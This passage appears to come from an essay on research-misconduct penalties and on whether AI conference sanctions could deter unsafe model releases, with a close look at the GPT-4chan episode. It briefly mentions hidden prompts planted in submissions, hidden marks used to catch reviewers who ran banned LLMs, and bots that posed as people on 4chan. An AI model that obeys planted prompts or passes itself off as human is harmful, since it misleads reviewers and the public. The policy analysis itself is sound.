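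Such a penalty may not be a hardship for people who have left academic research. Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma, falsified data in two grant applications. The Office of Research Integrity proposed three years each of supervision and exclusion from advisory work, and he did not contest the penalties. He now works for a biotechnology company, according to Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction*. A former laboratory technician at Washington State University received a three-year penalty more than five years after leaving his job there.

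### The revised federal rules

New rules apply to every allegation that a university receives on or after 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the new rules give universities 30 more days for an inquiry and 60 more for an investigation. The rules set no deadline for ORI's own review, which was by far the longest delay in the Fernández case.

Universities must now document the initial check of an allegation well enough for ORI to examine it later. They can add suspects to a case without opening a new inquiry for each. Recklessness is enough for a finding of misconduct, and the rules define it as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A supervisor who ignores clear warnings about a student's data could meet that definition.

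The most useful change for journals is that a university may now decide, during a case, who outside the institution needs to know about it. The rules name editors and co-authors as examples. Once the university has made a final finding, the duty of confidentiality no longer applies. Defino, in *ORI Makes First Misconduct Finding Since October; Concerns Agency Is ‘Slowing Down’*, quotes the lawyer Paul Thaler, who objects that "the whole world will see" that a researcher is under suspicion before anyone has established guilt. His objection is reasonable, but if the case is kept secret, readers will keep relying on a doubtful paper until it ends.

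ORI had proposed publishing notices about university cases that ended without a federal finding. Many commenters on the draft objected that this was overreach and a breach of confidentiality, and HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) dropped the idea. Cases like the 82 in 2025 will therefore stay private unless the universities disclose them.

### Losing access to experimental drugs

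The FDA can disqualify a doctor who runs clinical trials. FDA's *Clinical Investigators* gives two grounds: repeatedly or deliberately breaking the agency's rules, and repeatedly or deliberately submitting false reports to the agency or to the company behind the trial. A disqualified investigator may not receive experimental drugs or devices, or run any study supporting an application to sell a product the agency regulates. The process begins with a written notice, which the investigator can answer in writing or at an informal meeting. FDA officials then decide whether to accept the explanation, and a formal hearing may follow.

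A researcher debarred from grants can continue with private money, but a disqualified researcher loses access to the trial drugs, so disqualification can stop a dangerous trial regardless of who funds it.

The FDA also has its own penalty, debarment, which bars a person from working for companies that seek approval for drugs. In 2026 it debarred Matthew Teltser, who ran trials of asthma treatments, in an order published in the Federal Register. He had been convicted in June 2025 of making a false statement, according to PRIA's *Matthew Teltser*. His debarment was quick by past standards. In 2009 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 18 debarment proceedings and found that the time from conviction to debarment ranged from about one year to nearly eleven.

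Criminal cases over fabricated research are rare. The best known involves Dong-Pyou Han, an assistant professor at Iowa State University, who added human blood components to rabbit blood to make an HIV vaccine seem to work. His team received about $19 million in NIH grants based on the results. ORI at first settled for a three-year debarment, which a US senator publicly criticised as too light. Prosecutors then charged Han with making false statements, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to 57 months in prison.

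### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had altered their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, although there were already safer ways to protect the children of an infected father.

Publishers played a small part in what followed. He had submitted a manuscript about the twins to *Nature*, but no journal appears to have published it. *The CRISPR Journal* had just published an article in which He and his colleagues proposed ethical principles for editing embryos. It retracted the article in February 2019 because they had not disclosed that He was already doing such work. He had also not entered the trial in China's registry until November 2018, long after the pregnancy began. A journal that follows the medical editors' rule could have refused the manuscript for that reason alone.

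He Jiankui's employer and the state imposed far heavier penalties. The Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison, and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). It also convicted two collaborators and found that the group had forged ethics approval documents. Chinese authorities barred him for life from working in reproductive medicine and from applying for public research money.

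He left prison in April 2022 and soon announced a new laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapies for rare diseases. In 2023 Wuchang University of Technology, a private institution in Wuhan, gave him a post. The same year he proposed research on editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease.

The refusal to publish He Jiankui's work harmed him much less than his prison sentence did. He had already announced the twins in online videos and at an international summit, and scientists everywhere knew what he had done. The refusal also left other researchers without a full published account of the edits to check. The prison sentence kept him out of research while he served it, but he later returned.

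### What a retraction costs an author

A retraction can damage an author's reputation even if nobody formally punishes them. Economists have tried to measure the damage by tracking citations of the author's earlier papers, which the retraction does not directly affect.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) studied nearly 400 biomedical researchers at US institutions who had a paper retracted, and compared them with authors who had published in the same journals at the same time. Citations of the retracted authors' earlier work fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Eminent scientists lost more than others when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake.

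Lu and colleagues found a similar effect across all fields in *The Retraction Penalty* (2013). They matched each paper an author had published before a retraction with others that had almost the same citation history up to that point. After the retraction, citations to the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with the matched papers. The loss disappeared when authors had reported the problem themselves.

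This suggests that owning up helps, but the errors people report themselves are usually innocent. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be easier to excuse. Someone who confessed to fraud might be treated less kindly.

The average loss is also modest. A paper that would have drawn 20 citations in a year would lose one or two. Some of the harm falls on other researchers. In an earlier study of more than 1,100 retractions, Azoulay and other colleagues found that citations of related papers by different authors fell by 5% to 10%, and fell more after misconduct than after honest error. New funding for those lines of research fell too.

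A formal finding of misconduct is much more damaging than a retraction alone. Stern and colleagues (2014) reported that researchers whom ORI had found guilty typically published over 90% fewer papers afterwards. Many had lost their jobs or grants, so the drop reflects the combined effect of everything that happened to them. Memon and colleagues (2025) studied retractions of all kinds and found that authors often stopped publishing afterwards, especially those early in their careers, but those who continued still found collaborators.

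Employers often do nothing. *Post retraction citations among manuscripts reporting a radiology-imaging diagnostic method* observes that a retraction by itself "does not produce any consequence" for the author in most cases. Whether a retraction ruins a career seems to depend less on the journal's notice than on whether an employer or funder acts on it.

### Why editors refer cases to the employer

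The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises thousands of journals on misconduct. Its first guidelines, in 1999, allowed editors to refuse an offender's papers for a stated period. It has since become warier of bans, partly because of the legal risk. Under its retraction guidelines, the purpose of retracting a paper is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. COPE generally tells editors who suspect misconduct to ask the author for an explanation and, if it is unsatisfactory, to ask the author's institution to investigate.

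Editors have good reasons to follow this advice. They cannot enter a laboratory or interview its staff, and an image that looks manipulated does not show who manipulated it. The employer can find out, and its contract with the author allows it to impose a penalty.

However, an editor can correct a paper without waiting for a verdict. COPE's guidelines on cooperation with institutions state that misleading research may need correction "even when allegations of misconduct by researchers are not upheld". COPE also advises editors on how to share suspicions with one another, so that journals dealing with the same author do not each start from nothing.

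Machine learning venues have been much more willing to punish people directly, partly because many of their cases involve an invented reference or a hidden prompt, which the organisers can see in the submitted file. For falsified experiments, a program chair is in the same position as a journal editor, so COPE's advice would suit both.

### Slow, private and hard to evaluate

The system depends on universities, which have reasons to avoid an adverse finding, since it can embarrass them and oblige them to return grant money. Rice reported its case to ORI, as it had to, but its settlement with Fernández would have made it hard for a future employer to learn why he left. A university may also have a motive to find misconduct. A former undergraduate in the Fernández group told Retraction Watch that some of Rice's leaders simply wanted him out.

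The US Office of Research Integrity can discipline a university that breaks the rules, and in extreme cases stop its health research funding. It handled 18 compliance reviews in 2025, when more than 6,000 institutions had assurances on file.

Long delays weaken the penalties. Ivana Frech, formerly of the University of Utah, received a three-year debarment after a ten-year investigation. She sued to overturn it and lost in December 2025, with eight months of the debarment left. Delays are also unfair to innocent researchers, whose witnesses may have moved away or forgotten what happened.

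Even a finding by ORI does not guarantee that the literature gets corrected, because only a journal can retract a paper. The study of 343 cases identified 32 papers that journals had not retracted even though ORI had said they should. Publicity sometimes helps, because it lets readers check a researcher's other papers, which they could not do if the university had kept the case private. After Retraction Watch reported in March 2026 that a former researcher at Mount Sinai in New York had falsified images, a reader ran his other papers through an AI tool that detects duplicates. The tool found one in a 2019 paper that ORI's finding had not covered, and the journal retracted the paper four months later.

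There is little evidence on whether these penalties deter misconduct. Lu and colleagues suggest that fear of losing citations may discourage false results, but they measured what happens to authors afterwards, not how many would have cheated without that fear. The fall in ORI's findings from six to two could mean that researchers had become more honest, but a staff shortage is a more likely explanation. For a researcher weighing the risks in 2025, a federal penalty was severe but very unlikely, and perhaps a decade away. Dismissal by the university was a more realistic threat, though universities rarely publish how often they dismiss people.

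### Compared with machine learning

| | Machine learning venues | US biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Program chairs or moderators, mostly volunteers | The university, then ORI; the FDA for clinical trials |
| Evidence they can obtain | Submitted files, reviews and website records | Laboratory records and interviews with staff |
| Standard of proof | Often unstated | More likely than not |
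| Typical penalty | Rejection of papers, or a ban of a year or more | University discipline; three years of supervision or debarment after a federal finding |
| Appeal | None for many desk rejections; otherwise usually within the same organisation | An administrative law judge, then a federal court |
| Time taken | Days to months | Months to more than ten years |

Biomedicine is better at establishing what happened and gives the accused a judge from outside their field. Conferences act far more quickly, which matters for deterrence. Reviewers who broke ICML's rule had their papers rejected within weeks. The two approaches suit different offences, and ORI's procedure would be far out of proportion to a late review or an invented reference.

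The main gap in machine learning is the investigation of falsified research, which conferences cannot do alone. ORI can investigate only if federal health money funded the work. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic computer science, has an inspector general with a similar role, but Retraction Watch reported in early 2025 that most, and perhaps all, of that office's research investigators were leaving. Neither office covers research that a company funds itself. When ByteDance accused an intern of sabotaging its models, it carried out its own investigation and then had to sue.

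## Could venue penalties deter the unsafe release of AI models?

In earlier cases, venues penalized people for what they wrote, reviewed or did in an experiment. Releasing an AI model is a separate act, and often no paper accompanies it. A release counts as unsafe here if someone makes a model, its weights or a dangerous capability available without reasonable testing, safeguards or disclosure, even if no harm follows. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

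Venues have the most influence when a model comes with a paper, and some have written rules for that situation.

### What conferences ask of authors who release models

NeurIPS states in its Code of Ethics that models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use", such as making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. Authors who expose a security flaw in someone else's system should follow the owner's procedure for reporting it. NeurIPS also encourages authors to make code and weights accessible so that outsiders can examine them. It is hard to control the use of a risky model while making its weights accessible, and the Code of Ethics does not define a high risk or a necessary safeguard.

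NeurIPS requires every paper to include a checklist. One question is whether the authors describe "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models that people could easily misuse. According to a copy of the checklist guidelines, the chairs desk-reject any paper that leaves the checklist out. But NeurIPS tells reviewers in its handbook that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors should get credit for being open about limitations. Authors can therefore be penalized more for leaving out the checklist than for leaving out the safeguards.

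In language technology, ACL Rolling Review suggests gated release (giving a model only to approved users) as one way to reduce risk. Its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, so readers can now compare what authors promised with what they did.

NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status for a breach of its code. It also reserves the right to investigate after the conference, which might cover authors who release a dangerous model after publication. The list of penalties mentions "the colluding parties", so the organisers seem to have copied it from their rule on collusion.

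There is no clear public case of a conference penalising a paper for an unsafe release. The nearest evidence is from NeurIPS 2021, where ethics reviewers recommended limits on distributing some papers' data or code. Bengio and colleagues wrote that common problems that year also included attacks on publicly deployed systems whose operators had not been properly told before publication. Some of the year's eight conditional acceptances may have involved such limits, but the chairs published neither the conditions nor the ethical problem behind the one rejection.

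### When a penalty deters

The usual model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice between expected costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a penalty deters when

p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, L is the loss if that happens, and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Dividing both sides by L shows that p must be greater than G/L. If the gain is larger than the loss, no penalty of that size can work, because p cannot exceed 1. The relevant p is also the offender's own estimate, so a penalty that nobody has heard of deters nobody.

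In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but research on crime suggests that people respond much more to the chance. Daniel Nagin concluded in his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the likelihood of getting caught deters more reliably than a longer sentence does. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending among young offenders in Florida fell by only about 2% when they turned 18, even though they then faced much harsher sentences.

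A programme in Hawaii tried quick and certain penalties for people on probation. Judges had often ignored violations for months and then imposed a long prison term. The programme instead promptly jailed people for a few days after every failed drug test or missed appointment. In a randomised trial, participants were 55% less likely to be arrested again within a year than people on ordinary probation. But a later trial in four other states found no overall reduction in arrests, so such penalties do not work everywhere.

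Researchers and companies may weigh risks more carefully than teenagers in Florida do, so the severity of a penalty may matter more to them. Even so, the formula implies a limit on what any venue can achieve.

### A reviewer and a company

Two examples show that limit. All the values in them are invented, except where the text refers to ICML.

Suppose that using a banned LLM saves a reviewer four hours, and that losing a paper takes the equivalent of 100 hours in revision, resubmission and delay. The penalty deters if the reviewer thinks the chance of losing the paper is above 4%. At ICML in 2026, the hidden marks caught roughly one offender in six. At that rate, the expected loss is about 17 hours, four times the time saved.

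Yet 22.5% of the ICML reviewers who answered the survey admitted breaking the ban. Some had no paper at stake, and others may have realised that polishing their own prose was much less risky than pasting in a whole review. ICML had also never imposed this penalty before. A reviewer who put the risk of being penalised at 1% would have expected to lose one hour and save four. ICML could deter that reviewer by raising the penalty from the equivalent of 100 hours to more than 400, or by convincing them that the risk was 5%.

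Suppose a company has 20 papers at a conference, each worth $500,000 to it in recruitment and reputation. It is about to launch a product that will earn $1 billion a year, and proper safety tests would delay the launch by three months, costing the company $250 million. If it skips the tests and the conference is certain to reject all 20 papers, the company loses $10 million but avoids losing $250 million. Each paper would have to be worth more than $12.5 million for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

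Deterrence depends on the cost of the missing safeguard, however, not on the product's total revenue. If the company could finish the tests in two days, the delay would cost about $5.5 million, and a certain loss of 20 papers would outweigh it. A conference might therefore persuade a company to take a cheap step, such as publishing the results of tests it has already run. Punishment would still need to be likely. In the case of the two-day delay, the threat would fail if the company put the chance of punishment below 55%.

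### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a language model he called GPT-4chan. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reported that Kilcher had trained the model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism. According to The Gradient (2022), bots running the model then posed as people and wrote over 30,000 posts on the same board within a few days. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and published code for running it.

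Hugging Face at first kept the model online. Its chief executive explained why in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page. He thought the experiment on 4chan was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that the model could help researchers study abusive language. He had required that the documentation warn people about the model and that the site's own tool for trying it out stay off.

Critics replied that anyone could still download the files and build a bot. Hugging Face quickly released a feature for restricting access, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had posted a link to a copy on the Internet Archive. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before releasing the model, but the feature was not ready.

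On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's use of the bots, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signatories included Samy Bengio, who had helped run the NeurIPS ethics review the year before, and Thomas Dietterich, who later announced arXiv's one-year ban. Both had experience of running venues, but the statement did not call on any venue to act.

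Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that nobody had shown any actual harm from the model. Others disliked the statement even though they agreed about the release. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed unrestricted use of the model but thought a letter against one independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

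No conference could have rejected GPT-4chan, because Kilcher never submitted a paper about it. The Gradient reports that he planned a paper on whether the forum's users could tell the bots from people, but dropped the idea. Review would have come too late to prevent the posts, as in the Reddit experiment, but it might have corrected his claim that the model was more truthful than OpenAI's GPT-3. Both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice test behind part of that claim.

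The Gradient also names four research papers whose authors trained models to produce hate speech, mainly to improve software that detects it. None of those authors released such a model. This is weak evidence that people who expect reviewers to read their work are more careful, though careful people may just be more likely to write papers.

Only the organisation hosting GPT-4chan's files limited the model's spread. It could act at once, without a finding of misconduct, but it acted after copies had already spread.

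### How companies release models in 2026

Large AI companies now announce models on their own websites, usually with a system card (a document describing the model's abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards). They don't need a conference's approval to publish either.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) discusses the American company Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes evaluated the model independently. But Anthropic had blacked out key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure anyone can currently observe. They also cite a transparency index on which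 AI developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025.

Outside evaluators do not fully make up for this. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A conference could insist on fuller disclosure only if the companies wanted to publish there.

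### How much companies still publish

Many AI companies publish little or no research. In August 2026 the Chinese news site 科学网 described a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues of 317 private AI companies that had at some point been worth over $1 billion. They counted papers and preprints on which a company's employee was the first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, and all 317 together accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers in 2025. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers.

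These figures understate what the companies make public, because the study did not count blog posts or technical reports. It also covered only private companies, so it left out Google, which publishes far more. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) lists over 175 accepted papers at that one conference. At the invented price of $500,000 each, they would be worth about $88 million, well short of the $250 million in the example. NVIDIA's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026) counts 74 papers at ICML 2026, or about 1% of those accepted.

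Companies' share of conference papers has fallen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that large technology companies funded 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, among 56,800 papers from five conferences, the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped notably by 2024. But the conferences grew so quickly that companies may have published more papers even as their share fell.

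The counts also do not show which results companies hold back. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, as relayed by the newsletter ExoBrain, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 conference paper. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told 科学网 that this paper had become a cautionary tale because nobody paid Google for the idea. If companies still publish minor results but keep their most valuable ones secret, a conference ban threatens only the work they value least.

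### Pressure through staff, sponsors and users

A company's researchers may care about a ban more than the company does. According to AI World, many leading authors at NeurIPS hold posts at both a university and an AI laboratory, and they need publications for the university post. Companies compete hard for such people. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, attributes advances in AI models to the world's elite researchers. If a ban drove away even a few of them, their departure might harm the company much more than losing the papers would.

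There is a little evidence that researchers leave over limits on publishing. ExoBrain reports that Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, gave such limits as one of his reasons for leaving. However, OpenAI imposed those limits itself, so it was presumably willing to lose some people. A ban would also penalize blameless staff. For example, a safety researcher could lose a paper because managers ignored their advice to run more tests.

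Conferences could put pressure on a company directly by refusing its sponsorship. Google, for example, was a Diamond Sponsor of NeurIPS in 2025 and had a booth there. Refusing sponsorship would not affect the papers of the company's researchers, and a conference can turn down a sponsor without proving misconduct. The conference would lose income, though, and the company could recruit elsewhere. Organisers could also stop inviting the company's leaders to give talks. They would lose almost nothing by doing so, but few people would notice.

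Conferences can act more directly by setting conditions on the files that authors release. NeurIPS (2026) now requires anyone who submits a dataset to its evaluations and datasets track to describe, in a standard machine-readable file, how they made it, what its limits are and how others should use it. A conference could similarly accept a paper about a risky model only if its authors restricted access to the weights. But authors often release a model before they submit the paper, which would be too late for such a condition. The conference would have to judge the earlier release, so that authors knew beforehand that releasing a model carelessly could get their paper rejected.

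Such a condition does not affect companies that submit no papers. To reach them, conferences could refuse results obtained with models whose developers had not documented their safety tests. NVIDIA advertises its count of 145 ICML 2026 papers that cite its Nemotron models and datasets, so it clearly values this use. NeurIPS already has a similar rule for data, under which authors should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. A rule on models would need the same exception, because otherwise outsiders could not publish evidence that a badly tested model is dangerous. The rule would still burden academics who had no part in the release, and it would matter little to a company that earns its money from customers other than researchers.

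### Proposals from 2018 to 2026

In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues in an ACM group for younger computer scientists proposed, in *It's Time to Do Something*, that reviewers insist authors discuss the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits. Reviewers would hold back papers that left out harms, but would not reject a paper merely for disclosing serious ones. NeurIPS introduced a similar requirement in 2020. In May 2022, a month before GPT-4chan, a group at Stanford called for shared norms on releasing large models. The 2025 proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track would let researchers challenge papers after publication.

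The most detailed recent proposal, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, would have NeurIPS demand evidence from any paper arguing that an advanced model is safe enough, has adequate safeguards or is ready for release. The rule would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It would also cover smaller models if a paper tests them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or attacking computers without human direction.

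Authors would list each safety claim, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing the test materials would not materially raise the risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | An ordinary empirical result |
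| Controlled | Publishing them would be risky, but experts could examine them in confidence | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | A strong but qualified result |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of the reasons | Background only, not that a model is safe to release |

NeurIPS would introduce the scheme over three years. In the first year, it would only add five questions to the checklist. In the second, a panel of five to seven people from academia and government AI safety institutes would examine confidential material for at most five papers. Penalties would begin in the third. If authors did not justify their level of disclosure, reviewers would ask for a revision. If authors refused to move to a different level, the area chair would treat their claim as weaker. NeurIPS would desk-reject a paper only if its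 authors had claimed the controlled level in bad faith.

Venue penalties would probably change little in their first year. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* tests whether earlier checklists made authors document their experiments better. It follows seven kinds of information at five conferences and compares the yearly rate of improvement before and after each conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. The rate rose in 15 of the 35 comparisons, no more than chance would produce. The exception was hardware, which authors reported more often at all five conferences, most of all at NeurIPS. That improvement may not extend to safety tests, because describing a test for biological weapons takes far more work than the one line needed to name a computer chip, and may reveal many more secrets.

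The proposal also applies only to claims, not to releases, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge. A company could release an untested model, submit no paper about its safety, and break none of these rules. It would lose the chance to cite a NeurIPS paper as proof that the model is safe. That loss matters if regulators rely on peer-reviewed research, and Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Office uses such research when developing standards.

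### Objections

Companies might respond to stricter rules by publishing less. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company cannot show its evidence even to a confidential panel, there is reason to doubt its claim. They also argue that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. The first argument is convincing, but the second is hard to reconcile with the publication figures and with how Anthropic documented Claude Mythos Preview.

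Less publication would also have drawbacks. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* warns that if companies move away from conferences, fewer of their errors may lead to corrections or retractions. A blog post has no editor who can retract it. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 科学网 that AI research may speed up the development of harmful models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. Less publication might be a benefit when a paper explains how to build a dangerous system.

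Safety research is especially exposed to such penalties. Researchers who study how models fail often publish attacks, or train a model to misbehave so that others can test ways to detect the misbehavior. A crude rule against releasing dangerous models or prompts would catch this work first, because its authors openly describe the danger. Much safety research also involves people at the large AI companies, so excluding a company would remove some of the papers outsiders use to check its models. The controlled level in the table would help, but five papers a year is very few, and the reviewers would come from a small group of specialists who often know one another. Vishwarupe and colleagues would shrink that group further by excluding anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years.

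The most serious objection is that penalties would fall mainly on people who are open and need to publish. If a doctoral student releases a model's weights with a paper, the conference can inspect the model and take away the publication, but it can do neither to a company that sells access to a far more powerful model through its website. Tran's complaint about the GPT-4chan statement was partly about this imbalance. A conference can exempt ordinary academic models by basing its conditions on what a model can do, as Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest. That would reduce the unfairness, but the conference still could not make the company submit a paper.

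### What trial registration offers, and what law would have to add

The medical editors' rule of 2005 changed what large companies did before publication, and parts of it would suit AI. Conferences could agree on a public registry and refuse any paper on a new model unless the developer had registered it before release. The entry would list the planned safety tests, the results that would count as too dangerous, and the safeguards. As with trials, developers would commit themselves before they knew the results, and an editor would only have to compare the registration and release dates. Registering would take little effort, and the company example suggests that venues can enforce demands of that kind. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would have to act together, or authors would submit to a conference that did not require registration.

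Registration would be harder to define for AI models than it was for clinical trials. A trial begins when the first patient enrols, but a company may update a model every few weeks and use it internally for months before selling it. Conferences would have to decide which changes made it a new model. They would also have less power than medical journals, because people can try an AI model themselves and few customers wait for a paper.

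A law would therefore have to impose the duty to test on every developer of a powerful model, whether or not it publishes papers. It would also have to give somebody the right to inspect test records and run further tests, a right that program chairs lack. Existing laws do part of this. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised methods. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

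The deterrence formula also applies to laws. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is too little to deter the company that gains $250 million by skipping its tests. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the same company had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above 83%. The FDA's record on unreported trials suggests that regulators rarely make a fine that likely.

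An order to withdraw a product, by contrast, takes away the gain from releasing it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. That is a serious threat to a company that sells access through its own servers, since the company can switch the model off. Withdrawal is much less effective once the weights are public, as Hugging Face found with GPT-4chan. For open models, a regulator would have to check the tests and safeguards before release.
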